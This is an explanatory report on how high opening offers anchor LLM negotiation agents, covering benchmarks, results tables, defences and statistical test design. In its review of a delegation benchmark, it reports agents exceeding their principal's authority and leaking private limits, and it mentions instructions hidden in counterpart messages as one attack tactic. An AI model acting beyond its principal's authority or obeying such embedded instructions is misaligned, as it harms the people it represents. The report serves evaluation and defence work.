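Oh and colleagues used the score to improve buyers as well as to grade them. They put the formula in the buyer's prompt and asked the buyer to make the lowest realistic estimate of the seller's cost and to calculate its own score for possible deals. They compared this with ReAct, a standard method in which a model writes down its thoughts before each action. The figures below are for sales of a single product, with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the seller. Profit is the buyer's limit minus the price, averaged over all attempts, with failures counted as zero.

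| Buyer | Profit with ReAct | Profit with MERIT feedback | Deals closed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.5 | $30.7 | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | $14.4 | $24.1 | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.1 | $19.6 | 99.8% |

Buyers given the feedback gained money and lost almost no deals. This doesn't show that the feedback reduces anchoring, because the comparison didn't vary the opening offer for each buyer. The feedback may instead have made buyers tougher whatever the opening offer.

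The formula may not be what improves the buyer's results. Oh and colleagues gave a Gemini model some dialogues from buyers that had received the feedback and had it write a prompt that would guide other buyers to think the same way. The new prompt left out the formula and only asked the buyer to consider the seller's likely cost, how flexible the seller seemed, and how the seller would react to the next offer. With GPT-4o as the buyer of a single product, that prompt raised the MERIT score from 1.12 to 1.64, about as much as the feedback did (1.61). This is promising for reducing anchoring, since a buyer with its own estimate of the seller's cost can reason from something other than the asking price. But a buyer that bases its estimate on the asking price would still be anchored.

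### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old. Takenami and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1 and other models from 2024 and early 2025, and Oh and colleagues varied the camera's opening price only for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 models. There seems to be no published repetition of either experiment with models from late 2026, so nobody yet knows how much a high opening offer costs a current agent.

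*Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), the closest recent study, varied which side opened but not the size of the opening offer. It tested ten models in seller-first and buyer-first negotiations and varied how much each side knew about the other's limit. When the seller opened and the agents could exchange only two messages, giving the seller exact information about the buyer's limit raised the seller's share of the surplus for all ten models, compared with giving both sides rough information. When the buyer opened, giving exact information to the seller alone left the seller's share unchanged or lower for nine of the ten. Results were less consistent in longer conversations.

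This can be explained without anchoring. When a game has only two messages, the opening offer is almost take-it-or-leave-it, so a seller who opens and knows the buyer's limit can price just below it. That knowledge is much less useful to a seller who has to answer the buyer's offer. A tester who compares seller-first with buyer-first games must therefore keep each side's information the same, or an advantage from knowing more could look like one from anchoring.

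Which agent made the first offer also mattered little in Liang and Xu's supply-chain games, which used models up to GPT-5.2. But the agents chose their own opening offers, so the result doesn't show how an extreme one would affect the outcome.

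## Testing against a scripted counterpart

When two models bargain, a seller that opens higher may also concede more slowly, so the final price reflects both models' behaviour. A scripted counterpart avoids this problem because its offers follow a fixed program. The tester knows the seller's limit, how it chooses its opening offer and how fast it lowers its price, and can pair every buyer with the same seller. If one buyer then pays more than another, the difference comes from the buyers, or from chance if the program includes random draws.

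### How TERMS-Bench works

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues released TERMS-Bench, in which an agent bargains over a single price with a simulated opponent for up to ten rounds. Each negotiation runs as follows:

1. The program draws both sides' limits. In a third of the negotiations the seller's limit is above the buyer's, so the agent should leave without a deal.
2. It draws the opponent's urgency and its stance. The agent sees neither of these, nor the opponent's limit.
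3. One side opens. If it is the opponent, the program draws at random how harsh the opening will be.
4. After each offer from the agent, the opponent accepts, makes a counteroffer or walks away. It never accepts a price beyond its limit, and it walks away only from the halfway point on, and only if the agent's latest offer is beyond that limit.
5. GPT-5.2 puts the opponent's move into words, but cannot change the price.

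Apart from a small random error, a simulated seller's opening is

opening = limit + harshness × adjustment × (highest permitted price − limit)

Harshness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The adjustment is lower for urgent sellers and higher for aggressive ones, and is 0.85 for a neutral seller of average urgency. If prices can go up to 100 and that neutral seller has a limit of 40, it opens at about 50 when harshness is 0.2 and about 81 when harshness is 0.8. A buyer therefore can't work out the exact limit from the opening, but the opening is still evidence of it, because a seller with a limit of 60 would open higher at the same harshness. The justified slope in this test is therefore above zero.

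The seller then gives up part of the remaining distance to its limit in each counteroffer. If the buyer hasn't conceded recently, a neutral seller of average urgency gives up 26% and an aggressive one, the most hostile type, gives up 16%. Buyers who concede quickly get less in return. The aggressive seller gives up 3% instead of 16% if the buyer has been raising its offers by 5% of the price range per round.

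There are six families of opponent, and the agent isn't told which one it faces.

| Family | Reaction to the agent's recent concessions | What its tone reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mild | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Mild | Nothing |
| Expressive | Strong | Its stance |
| Strategic | Strong | Nothing |
| Stochastic | Moderate, with noisy prices | A little about its stance |
| Adversarial | Strongest | Always tense and pressing |

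Each agent plays 1,800 negotiations, 100 for each combination of family and scenario type (ordinary, urgent opponent, no deal possible). It is the buyer in half of them and makes the first offer in half. All 13 agents get the same 1,800 draws of limits, stances and harshness.

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 93% of the possible deals, but their shares of the surplus varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 69%, GPT-5.5 61% and GPT-5.4 53%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 19%, less than the 39% won by a simple rule that gives up 30% of the distance to its own limit with each offer. All of these models have since been superseded.

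The opponent families share parts, so pairs of them work as controlled experiments. Candid and Taciturn opponents follow the same pricing rule and differ only in whether their tone reveals their stance. The same is true of Expressive and Strategic opponents. All 13 models earned less when the tone was informative, by up to 7% of the bargaining zone, even though the extra information should have helped or at worst made no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

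### Results against hostile opponents

Four in five Adversarial opponents are aggressive, compared with one in three in the other families. The table shows the agent's share of the surplus in ordinary scenarios where a deal was possible.

| Agent | Adversarial | Average of the other five families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.66 | −0.08 |
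| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.56 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Rule conceding 30% per offer | 0.40 | 0.38 | +0.02 |
| Rule conceding 1% per offer | 0.19 | 0.27 | −0.08 |

The rule that concedes 1% per offer lost as much against hostile opponents as the models did, even though a formula can't be intimidated. Hostile opponents give less to a negotiator who concedes slowly. The faster rule lost nothing, so the loss depends on how an agent's concessions fit the opponent's program. A lower score against hostile opponents therefore doesn't measure how susceptible a model is to hostile openings and messages.

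Aggressive opponents also open further from their limits, concede less and write more threatening messages, so to isolate the effect of the opening, a tester would compare soft and harsh openings within one opponent family, using only the negotiations in which the opponent opened. TERMS-Bench records the harshness of each opening, and Zhang and colleagues suggest fixing it in soft, medium and harsh bands for this purpose. They report their headline results by opponent family and scenario type.

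This analysis should use the harshness value itself rather than the benchmark's score for how difficult an opening is, because that score reaches its maximum once the opening is half a bargaining zone away from the opponent's limit. The typical zone is about 25 wide on a price range of 100, so an opening only 12 above the limit already gets the top score. For the seller with a limit of 40, over 90% of openings get the top score, so 55 and 80 would count as equally extreme.

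One variant tests a more useful anchor by showing the agent the reference price and price history for each of 831 real Amazon products. All eleven models tested lost less from informative tone in this variant. Zhang and colleagues think the reference price partly protected the agents from reacting to the opponent's words. It might also protect them from harsh openings, but that needs a separate test because the comparison also changed the size of the price range and the bargaining zone.

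### Poor inference or poor action

An agent may pay too much after a high opening because it wrongly infers that the seller's limit is high. Or it may estimate the limit well and still bid too much. Zhang and colleagues separate these failures by replaying the same scenarios with more information:

- **Base:** the agent has to infer the opponent's type from prices and messages.
- **Exact beliefs:** each round, it also gets the conclusions that Bayes' rule supports, including the expected limit, a 90% range for it and the probability of each stance.
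- **True type:** it is told the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance.
- **Reference policy:** a program that knows the opponent's rules works backwards from the last round to find the best move.

Suppose an agent earns 10 on average in the base condition, 11 with exact beliefs and 14 with the true type, while the reference policy earns 15. The gap is 5, of which better inference accounts for 1, removing the remaining uncertainty for 3, and acting well on full information for 1. The table shows this breakdown as a percentage of each model's gap.

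| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o mini is the clearest case of poor action, because it gained almost nothing from knowing the opponent's limit. Claude Opus 4.7 did very well with that knowledge. Its figure is negative because it beat the reference policy, which is only approximate.

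The small gains from exact beliefs are harder to interpret. The more likely explanation is that the agents could use a single known limit but couldn't turn a range of possible limits into a better offer. Another possibility is that they had already inferred the opponent's type well, but the errors in every leading model's stated beliefs stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* describes a similar case, in which a buyer correctly identified what mattered most to the seller before anyone had made an offer. Final prices in that study still followed the first offer.

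These percentages describe the whole gap between an agent and the reference policy, and anchoring may be only a small part of it. To study anchoring, a tester could run each information condition with soft and harsh openings. If the response slope falls sharply once the agent has exact beliefs, the agent was misreading the opening. If the slope stays high when the agent knows the seller's true type, the problem is how the agent acts. An agent that knows the type could still reasonably show a small slope, because a seller that starts higher takes longer to come down, which makes waiting less attractive.

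### A lowball opening with slow concessions

Agents in TERMS-Bench bargain for themselves, but *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which the agent bargains for a principal who has given it instructions. In one scenario, the principal, Ethan, has a $5,450 hospital bill. His agent may settle for up to $2,650 on its own, must ask him about anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and may never agree to more than $3,600.

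The benchmark has 252 such situations, from refunds to flat-sharing, and runs each one under seven tactics. One is a cooperative control. In lowballing, the counterpart opens with an extreme offer and concedes slowly. In stonewalling, it claims that its offer is final. The other four (false urgency, invented rules, attempts to get private information, and instructions hidden in a message to the agent) keep the control's prices and change only the wording.

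Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 205 of the situations. The main measure is faithful success, which requires the agent to reach a deal within the principal's limit if one is possible and to make no deal otherwise. The agent also must not exceed its authority or reveal private information, including the limit.

| Model | Success, cooperative control | Success, lowball |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 82% | 78% |
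| Gemma-4-31B | 81% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27% | 14% |
| Average of all 17 | 38% | 30% |

In situation-by-situation comparisons, lowballing reduced success by 7 percentage points, and success was lower in 16 of the 17 models. Breaches of duty rose by 6 percentage points. False urgency and invented rules had no detectable effect on success.

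The lowball tactic changes the opening and the speed of concessions together, so these results can't show which one did the damage. Take a seller with a limit of 70 that gives up either 10% or 30% of the remaining distance each round. After three concessions, its price is:

| Opening | Fast concessions (30%) | Slow concessions (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 83.7 | 99.2 |
| 150 | 97.4 | 128.3 |

Slow concessions from 110 leave the buyer facing about the same price as fast concessions from 150. With only ten turns, slow concessions could also cause more negotiations to fail. Testing both opening offers at both concession speeds would separate the effect of the opening from the effect of the speed.

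Faithful success also leaves out much of the effect anchoring might have. If Ethan's agent could have settled for $2,650 but is drawn up to $3,600, the deal still counts as a success as long as Ethan approves it. Liu reports how lowballing affected success, breaches and disclosure of the limit, but not how it affected the price.

Disclosure can also look like anchoring. When an agent reveals its limit, the program offers exactly that amount and makes no further concessions. In one negotiation over a broadband credit, the program, playing the company, offered $140. The agent asked for $165 but said it couldn't go below $145, and they settled at $145. Someone who saw only the prices might think the agent had anchored on $140. Lowballing increased such disclosures by about 3 points, so testers should read the messages as well as the offers.

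### Rule-based agents and a guard in code

Liu also ran simple programs in place of the language models. One accepted the first offer and violated the principal's limit in 99% of scenarios. Another never conceded, and the other side walked away in 97%. Anchoring cannot affect the second program's offers, but it succeeded in only 13% of scenarios, mostly ones where walking away was right.

A more careful program shared useful evidence, asked for a supervisor when the other side called its offer final, and sought approval when necessary. It succeeded in 92% of scenarios, against 75% for the best language model. This shows that the tasks are solvable, although the program's author knew how the benchmark labels sensitive documents. Adding one sentence that revealed the principal's limit cut the program's surplus from 70% of the best achievable to zero.

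Programs like these are an easy way to check a new test. A buyer that ignores the opening offer should produce a response slope of zero, and a buyer programmed to raise its bid by 0.3 for each extra unit in the opening offer should produce a slope of 0.3. If the measured slope is wrong in either case, the test is faulty.

One defence Liu tried was a guard in ordinary code that checks binding steps against the principal's instructions. With Qwen3.5-9B, the guard reduced deals beyond the principal's limit from 4% of negotiations to none, and unauthorised steps from 12% to 2%. Faithful success rose only from 30% to 33%, which could be chance. It rose so little because the model kept revealing private information in its messages, which the guard doesn't read. A guard like this caps the loss from an extreme opening, but it doesn't help a buyer who could have paid 80 and is drawn up to a limit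 of 100.

These 17 models had at most about 120 billion parameters, and Liu ran them with reasoning switched off or set low. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest current agents would handle a lowball offer.

### A test with two openings

A short program can run a small version of this test. The buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 70. The program picks the seller's opening at random, either 110 or 150, and the tester states this in the buyer's prompt. The buyer then has no reason to let the opening affect its counteroffer, so the justified slope is zero. Both openings are above the buyer's limit, so the buyer can't reasonably accept either. The tester records the buyer's first counteroffer, whether the two sides reach a deal, and the final price.

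The response slope is the difference between the average first counteroffers divided by 40. Suppose the tester wants to detect a slope of 0.1, which is a shift of 4 in the counteroffer. The number of negotiations needed for each opening is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (shift)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it exists. If counteroffers have a standard deviation of 10, then n = 2 × 7.84 × 100/16 = 98 negotiations per opening, or 196 in total. Detecting a slope half as large takes four times as many, or 392 per opening.

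Testing each item with both openings can save many runs, because differences between items cancel out. If the counteroffers to the two openings have a correlation of 0.5 across items, 49 items are enough, with each item negotiated once at each opening.

A statistically insignificant slope doesn't prove that an agent resists anchoring. With 98 negotiations per opening, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 either side of the measured slope. An agent with a measured slope of zero could still have a true slope of 0.07 and bid 2.80 more after the higher opening.

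The final price is harder to interpret, because it can rise with the opening offer simply because the seller concedes by a fixed rule. Suppose the seller gives up 20% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, and a buyer always accepts the price on the table after five concessions. The buyer pays 83.1 when the seller opens at 110 and 96.2 when it opens at 150, so each extra unit in the opening offer adds 0.33 to the final price.

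One solution is to have the seller name the same prices after opening at 150 or 110, for example 98, 92, 87, 83 and 80, and accept any bid that matches the price it was about to name. A buyer who ignores the opening then pays the same either way. But the seller's first concession is 52 after the higher opening and 12 after the lower one, and a buyer may respond to its size. Running both versions would show how much this matters. Final prices may also vary more than first counteroffers. If their standard deviation is 15, detecting a shift of 4 takes about 221 completed deals per opening.

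### What scripts leave out

A scripted seller can't be persuaded by a good argument unless the script allows for it. In TERMS-Bench, the opponent's prices depend on the agent's offers, not its words, so an agent gets no credit for arguments that could have persuaded a real seller to lower the price. The opponents in SovereignNegotiation-Bench respond to evidence and requests for a supervisor, but only in ways that Liu wrote in advance.

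Scripted sellers don't learn from earlier negotiations. A real seller who noticed that opening at 150 worked better than opening at 110 would try 170 next, and might combine it with whatever story had worked on the last buyer. A test with fixed openings may therefore understate what a persistent seller could gain. Scripts can also be too harsh, since Liu notes that the benchmark's opponents exploit a revealed limit perfectly, while current language models often fail to.

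A sensible compromise is to test against scripts first and then check the results against less predictable opponents. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) does this for brokers who bargain with haulage companies. It compares five bargaining strategies in 105,000 scripted negotiations, enough to measure each strategy's agreement rate to within 0.7 percentage points, and then tests one of them in another 6,750 negotiations against hauliers played by language models. To study anchoring, the second stage should still set the seller's opening price at random and have a model play the seller only after that. If the buyer's first counteroffers match those from the scripted stage but its final prices rise more with the opening price, the extra rise comes from the later bargaining.

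## Choosing defences against anchors and extreme openings

The easiest defence against an extreme opening is to add a sentence to the agent's prompt. A tester can also have the agent decide what the item is worth before it sees the seller's price. The most drastic defence is to stop the language model from choosing prices at all.

### Telling negotiators what to think about

The best evidence for instructions comes from research on people. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments on price negotiations, some face to face and some by email. Whichever side opened got the better price. In *First offers in negotiations*, a review of the field, Oesch and Galinsky report that opening offers accounted for over half of the variation in final prices among experienced managers.

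The advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the recipient focused on information that contradicted the offer. That information was the other side's alternatives to a deal in the first experiment, the other side's reservation price in the second, and the recipient's own target price in the third. But Oesch and Galinsky report that the advantage persisted when recipients thought about their own alternatives or the other side's target.

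Suppose a buyer has a limit of 100 and a target of 75, and the seller opens at 150. Her target and her guess that the seller would accept 70 both suggest that 150 is far too high. Her alternative, another supplier who charges 100, is weaker evidence against the opening because it is closer to 150. If this explanation is right, a prompt that only repeats "never pay more than 100" directs the agent's attention to the wrong number.

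The explanation is less well supported than the result, because Petrowsky and colleagues found that higher openings made buyers report fewer rather than more thoughts in the item's favour. The result could also come from tougher bargaining. Suppose the price averages 85 when the seller opens and 75 when the buyer opens. If the instruction makes whoever receives the offer bargain hard enough to move the price by 5 in their favour, both averages become 80. The first-offer advantage disappears even though nobody has become less responsive to the size of an opening. Some toughening is likely, since Oesch and Galinsky report that people who focus on their targets also make more extreme opening offers.

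### Similar instructions for models

Two prompts for bargaining models resemble the ones that worked on people. In their warning, Takenami and colleagues told buyers to keep their target price in mind, and Oh and colleagues asked buyers to consider the seller's likely cost. Both prompts helped, but perhaps only by making the buyers tougher.

Tests on estimation questions are less realistic but easier to interpret. Huang and colleagues tried several prompts on two small models from 2024. The table shows the share of questions on which they counted the model as anchored.

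| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Think carefully before answering | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Some helpful background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Refine your first answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Set your own standard, then answer | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last prompt helped overall, and only with Llama. With that prompt, the anchored share on higher-or-lower questions fell from 38% to 19% for Llama and from 43% to 35% for Qwen. On slot-machine questions, it rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. The method may have failed there because slot-machine questions give the number first, so the model had already read it when it set its standard. However, the increase for Qwen was only about six questions.

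The instruction to restate every number, from *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, had a more consistent but very small effect. It lowered the anchoring score by an average of 0.015, or roughly a tenth of its typical level of about 0.16. The score rose for one of the seven models, DeepSeek-V3.

In late 2026, Jhang tested a different kind of prompt, which asks for five estimates with a weight for each and averages them. With random numbers as anchors, the prompt cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95, which is close to copying the anchor, to 0.34, but it raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly responded to random numbers even when they gave a single estimate, although GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly. The prompt can therefore help one model and harm another, and it may be unnecessary for a current model when the numbers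 are plainly random.

A well-known instruction for people is to "consider the opposite", which means looking for reasons the anchor might be wrong. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* explains that a high asking price draws attention to a house's strengths, such as spacious rooms. Looking for flaws, such as an old furnace, should counter this. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the instruction on a bargaining model with openings of different sizes. Such a test should include fair openings, because an agent that always looks for reasons to pay less may bid too low against an honest seller.

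### Fixing the numbers before reading the opening

Telling a model to disregard a number still leaves the number in the prompt. In a test of hindsight, Jhang found a sign that this matters. Models read about a situation and estimated how likely an outcome was. Some prompts revealed the outcome and told the model to set it aside. With those prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the outcome as less likely, on average, than when they hadn't seen it. They seem to have overcorrected, although the two questions were worded differently, which could also explain the gap.

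The alternative is to keep the opening away from the valuation. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* describes removing earlier scores from a judge's prompt as the direct way to avoid exposure, though it doesn't test this. For a buyer, the procedure could work like this:

1. A program holds back the seller's first message.
2. In a separate session, a model reads the item's description, market data and the principal's instructions. It writes down the item's value, the limit, a target and a first counteroffer, with reasons.
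3. The program stores these figures and passes the seller's message to the negotiating agent.
4. If the agent wants to change a figure, it must name the new evidence. The program sends that evidence, *without the seller's price*, to another separate session for a new valuation.

Suppose an agent is buying a used boat motor, and its principal has told it to pay no more than the motor is worth to her. In good condition, the motor would be worth 120. There is a 50% chance that the gearbox is worn, and a new one costs 40. The expected value is therefore 120 − 0.5 × 40 = 100. The agent records a limit of 100 and plans to open at 70% of that, or 70.

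The seller then asks for 150 and gives no reason. The message contains no information about the gearbox's condition, so the agent keeps its limit at 100 and counters at 70.

Now suppose the seller also sends a repair record showing that a workshop replaced the gearbox last year, and the workshop confirms it. The chance of a worn gearbox falls to, say, 5%. The expected value becomes 120 − 0.05 × 40 = 118, so the limit rises to 118 and the planned counteroffer to about 83. With the same record, the limit should also be 118 if the seller asks for 110. If the agent's limit rises to 130 after an opening of 150, the repair record doesn't explain the extra 12.

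If the principal had said "never more than 100", the limit would stay at 100 even with the record. The agent could tell her about the gearbox and ask whether she wants to raise the limit.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested this whole procedure on a bargaining model, but the nearest evidence suggests it could fail in two opposite ways. One is that the agent abandons its figures too easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in Cohen and Hage-Youssef's pricing experiment, where naming its own price first did not protect it from a user's later suggestion. The program therefore has to control changes to the stored figures, rather than leaving them to the agent.

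The agent may also cling to its first answer when it should change it. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which new facts can overturn an earlier conclusion. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 kept its initial answer in 43% of the conversations where the correct answer had changed, while GPT-5-mini did so in about 2%. On another type, GPT-5.1 did so in only 5%. An agent like GPT-5.1 might therefore stick to 100 even after seeing a genuine repair record. Doing the new valuation in a separate session should reduce this risk, because that session doesn't contain the old answer.

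Sellers also choose which evidence to show. A seller with a good gearbox record and a bad engine report will send only the gearbox record, so the valuation should include a check for missing evidence.

### Letting a program choose the price

A stronger defence is to let ordinary software choose each offer and use the language model only to write the message. Bergemann and colleagues trace this idea to a 2018 haggling system by He and colleagues, in which one component chose the move and another put it into words.

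*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as buyers. Its benchmark uses 930 Amazon products and takes each product's highest past price as the list price and its lowest as the seller's cost. Most buyers did badly against a seller played by GPT-3.5. Even GPT-4 closed only 38% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, and its total profit was negative because it sometimes paid more than its budget.

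In OG-Narrator, a method from Xia and colleagues, a fixed program called the offer generator sets the buyer's prices, and a language model writes the sentences around them. The method raised the buyers' deal rate from 26.67% to 88.88%. Xia and colleagues also report a tenfold increase in profit, which is hard to interpret because the buyers started with losses.

These gains don't measure anchoring. A program that keeps offers within the budget prevents overspending however high the seller opens, and closing more deals raises profit even if the prices are no better. Xia and colleagues also ran an anchoring test, with the anchor at a fixed multiple of the target price, but the headline gains come from a comparison that didn't vary the opening. The benchmark may also favour simple pricing rules. Its lowest prices average 51% of its highest, so a buyer who bids half the list price will often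 be close to the seller's cost. A real seller who knew about such a rule could raise the list price.

Later systems divide the work differently. *FishBargain* (2025), an agent for sellers on an online flea market, has a planner that chooses an action, such as answering a question or closing the deal, and a language model that writes the message. The planner's inputs include both sides' offers, so an extreme offer can still anchor it. In the environment that Bergemann and colleagues built, models make binding offers through a software command separate from their messages. This makes it clear what an agent has offered, but the model still chooses the price.

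A program resists anchoring only if its formula leaves out the opening. A buyer programmed to bid 60% of the asking price bids 66 after an opening of 110 and 90 after an opening of 150, a response slope of 0.6. The program must also decide which offers to accept. If the model makes that decision, it may still pay more after a higher opening, as GPT-4o did in the apartment dialogues, even though the opening doesn't affect the bids.

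A higher opening can also prevent a sale, even if the buyer's program ignores it when bidding. Suppose the program bids 60, 70, 78, 84 and 88, and accepts any price at or below its next planned bid. The seller's limit is 70, and the seller gives up 20% of the remaining distance to it each round. If the seller opens at 110, the program buys the item for 86.4. If the seller opens at 150, the seller is still asking 102.8 when the program bids 88. The sale fails if the program stops there. If it repeats 88 twice more, a seller who accepts any bid above their own next price will take it. How long the program keeps repeating its last bid is therefore as important as the bids themselves.

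The narrator can still do harm by revealing the buyer's limit, which is how models in Liu's tests failed despite a guard in code. In a split design, the program can prevent this by withholding the limit from the narrator, but the narrator may argue less well without information about how much room the buyer has.

### Making the first offer

An agent that makes the first offer chooses its price before hearing the seller's, and it may anchor the seller instead. Petrowsky and colleagues pooled studies of people and found that going first led to better prices on average. But 80% of true effects should fall between g = −0.32 and g = 1.16, so in some settings going first makes the price worse.

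Evidence from models is also mixed. Letting the buyer open helped two of the three old Gemini buyers that Oh and colleagues tested, but made little difference in Liang and Xu's experiment. In 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models, Bergemann and colleagues found that the most successful model opened far from its own limit and then conceded enough to reach a deal. It had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. With only five models, this may reflect general bargaining skill as much as the openings, but it does suggest that an ambitious opening doesn't necessarily make deals less likely.

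The main risk of making the first offer is offering more than the other side would have asked. Suppose a buyer opens at 60, but one seller in five is in a hurry and would have asked for only 50. If going first loses the buyer 10 with that seller and saves 3 with each of the other four, the average gain is only 0.4 per purchase. If two sellers in five are in a hurry, going first loses 2.2 on average.

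The risk grows when the other side knows more about the item, the case that *When your anchor sinks your boat* warns about. Columbia Business School reports Galinsky's advice that a negotiator who goes first should know the item's market value and its value to each side. An agent buying standard parts may know all of this, but one buying a used car knows much less about the car than its owner does.

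An opening offer can also reveal preferences when there are several terms to settle. Petrowsky and colleagues give the example of a recruiter and a job candidate who both prefer the same city for the job. If the candidate asks for that city first, the recruiter can pretend that agreeing is a concession and demand a lower salary in return.

Often the buyer can't open first, because the seller has already published a price. Even when the buyer does open, the seller may reply with 150. The agent still needs a valuation that doesn't depend on the seller's number.

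### Comparing cost, evidence and side effects

| Defence | Cost | Evidence from models | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A few words in the prompt | Effects vary by model, and some prompts make anchoring worse | May only make the agent tougher |
| Numbers fixed before reading | Extra sessions and market data for each item | Indirect | An early mistake in the valuation may persist |
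| Program chooses the price | Pricing rules for each type of deal | Large gains in deals closed; resistance depends on the formula | Misses information that the rules leave out |
| Opening first | Research into what the other side will accept | Mixed | May offer more than the seller would have asked |

These defences can be combined. A firm that buys many similar items could fix its limits in advance and let a program make the offers, since the cost of writing the program is spread over thousands of purchases. For a single purchase with many terms, the program may cost more than it saves, and it is more practical to do a blind valuation and then let the agent negotiate in its own words.

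All four defences can leave an agent ignoring openings that carry real information. In the earlier example with two kinds of seller, low-cost sellers open at 80 half the time. Suppose the item is worth 90 to the buyer, who makes one final offer. A buyer who uses the opening correctly earns 41 on average. A buyer who ignores it does best by always offering 50, which earns 40, a loss of only 1 per purchase.

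Now suppose low-cost sellers open at 80 only one time in ten. The opening is then much more informative, and the buyer who uses it earns 45. The buyer who ignores it still earns 40, so the loss from ignoring it grows to 5.

Developers could cause this problem by accident. If they adjust prompts or train an agent only on tests with random openings, the best-scoring agent will be one that ignores every opening, which is a mistake in a market where openings are informative. To avoid this, they should include some negotiations in which the opening does predict the seller's limit, tell the agent which kind of negotiation it is in, and check that its response slope rises to the justified slope and no further.

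A program that sets prices can likewise include the opening offer in its formula with a small weight, estimated from a market where the firm has learned what sellers would accept. Choosing the weight in advance lets the agent use the information in an asking price of 150 without the price itself affecting how much weight it gets.

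## Checking that a resistant agent is not merely a tough one

An agent that bids low against everyone can look as if high openings don't affect it. Suppose four buying agents, each with a limit of 100, take the earlier test, in which the seller's opening is randomly set to either 110 or 150. Because the buyers know the opening is random, their whole response slope is susceptibility.

| Buyer | Counteroffer after 110 | Counteroffer after 150 | Average | Slope | Description |
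|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | Tough and resistant |
| B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 0.5 | Tough but anchored |
| C | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 | Mild but resistant |
| D | 85 | 105 | 95 | 0.5 | Mild, anchored and over its limit |

A tester who tried only the opening of 110 couldn't tell A from B. With only the opening of 150, B would look better than C because B bids 80 and C bids 85, even though only C ignores the opening. The averages can mislead in the same way because they measure toughness (the level in the level-and-slope formula) rather than resistance.

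This matters most when someone is judging a defence. One defence might make D behave like B, which lowers every bid by 25 but leaves the slope at 0.5. Another might make D behave like C, which lowers the average bid by only 10 but removes the slope. Anyone comparing average prices would choose the first defence, even though it does nothing about anchoring. Comparing slopes takes more runs. If counteroffers have a standard deviation of 10, detecting a fall of 0.1 in the slope takes about 196 negotiations per opening with the defence and 196 without it. That is twice as many per version as detecting a slope of 0.1 in a single agent.

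D's bid of 105 also shows that it isn't firm, and fixing that can hide the anchoring. If a guard in code caps every bid at 100, D's bids become 85 and 100, and its slope drops to 0.375. If the tester had used openings of 150 and 190, D would bid 100 both times and seem perfectly resistant. The tester should therefore record each bid before the guard changes it.

### Why profit is a poor substitute

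Suppose each counteroffer is final, and the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90, whatever the opening offer. A bid of *p* in that range then earns the buyer (100 − *p*) × (*p* − 50)/40 on average.

A earns 10 and C earns 13.1. B earns 10 after the low opening and 15 after the high one, an average of 12.5. B beats A because it is anchored. B's usual bid of 60 is too low, and the high opening happens to move it closer to the best bid, 75, which earns 15.6. D earns 13.1 after the low opening and loses 5 after the high one.

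B's lucky result depends on the seller never opening much higher. If B's slope stays at 0.5, it bids 100 after an opening of 190 and earns nothing, while A still earns 10.

### Checks beyond two high openings

A buyer could pass the test with 110 and 150 by bidding 60 in every negotiation. To catch this, the tester needs cases where the right response is to close quickly, change the bid, or leave. In the table, the buyer's limit is still 100 and similar items sell for about 80. A well-calibrated buyer, one whose offers move exactly as far as the evidence justifies, plans to start at 70.

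| Case | Well-calibrated buyer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme openings of 110 and 150, picked at random | Bids 70 after both | Bids more after 150 |
| Fair opening of 80 | Bids 70, but takes 80 if the seller won't move | Holds out for 60 and loses the sale |
| Opening of 50, far too generous | Accepts, or bids less than 50 | Bids 60 or 70 because that was the plan |
| Opening backed by confirmed evidence | Raises its bid by what the evidence is worth | Ignores the evidence, or pays for the opening as well |
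| Seller's limit above 100 | Leaves without a deal | Pays more than 100 |

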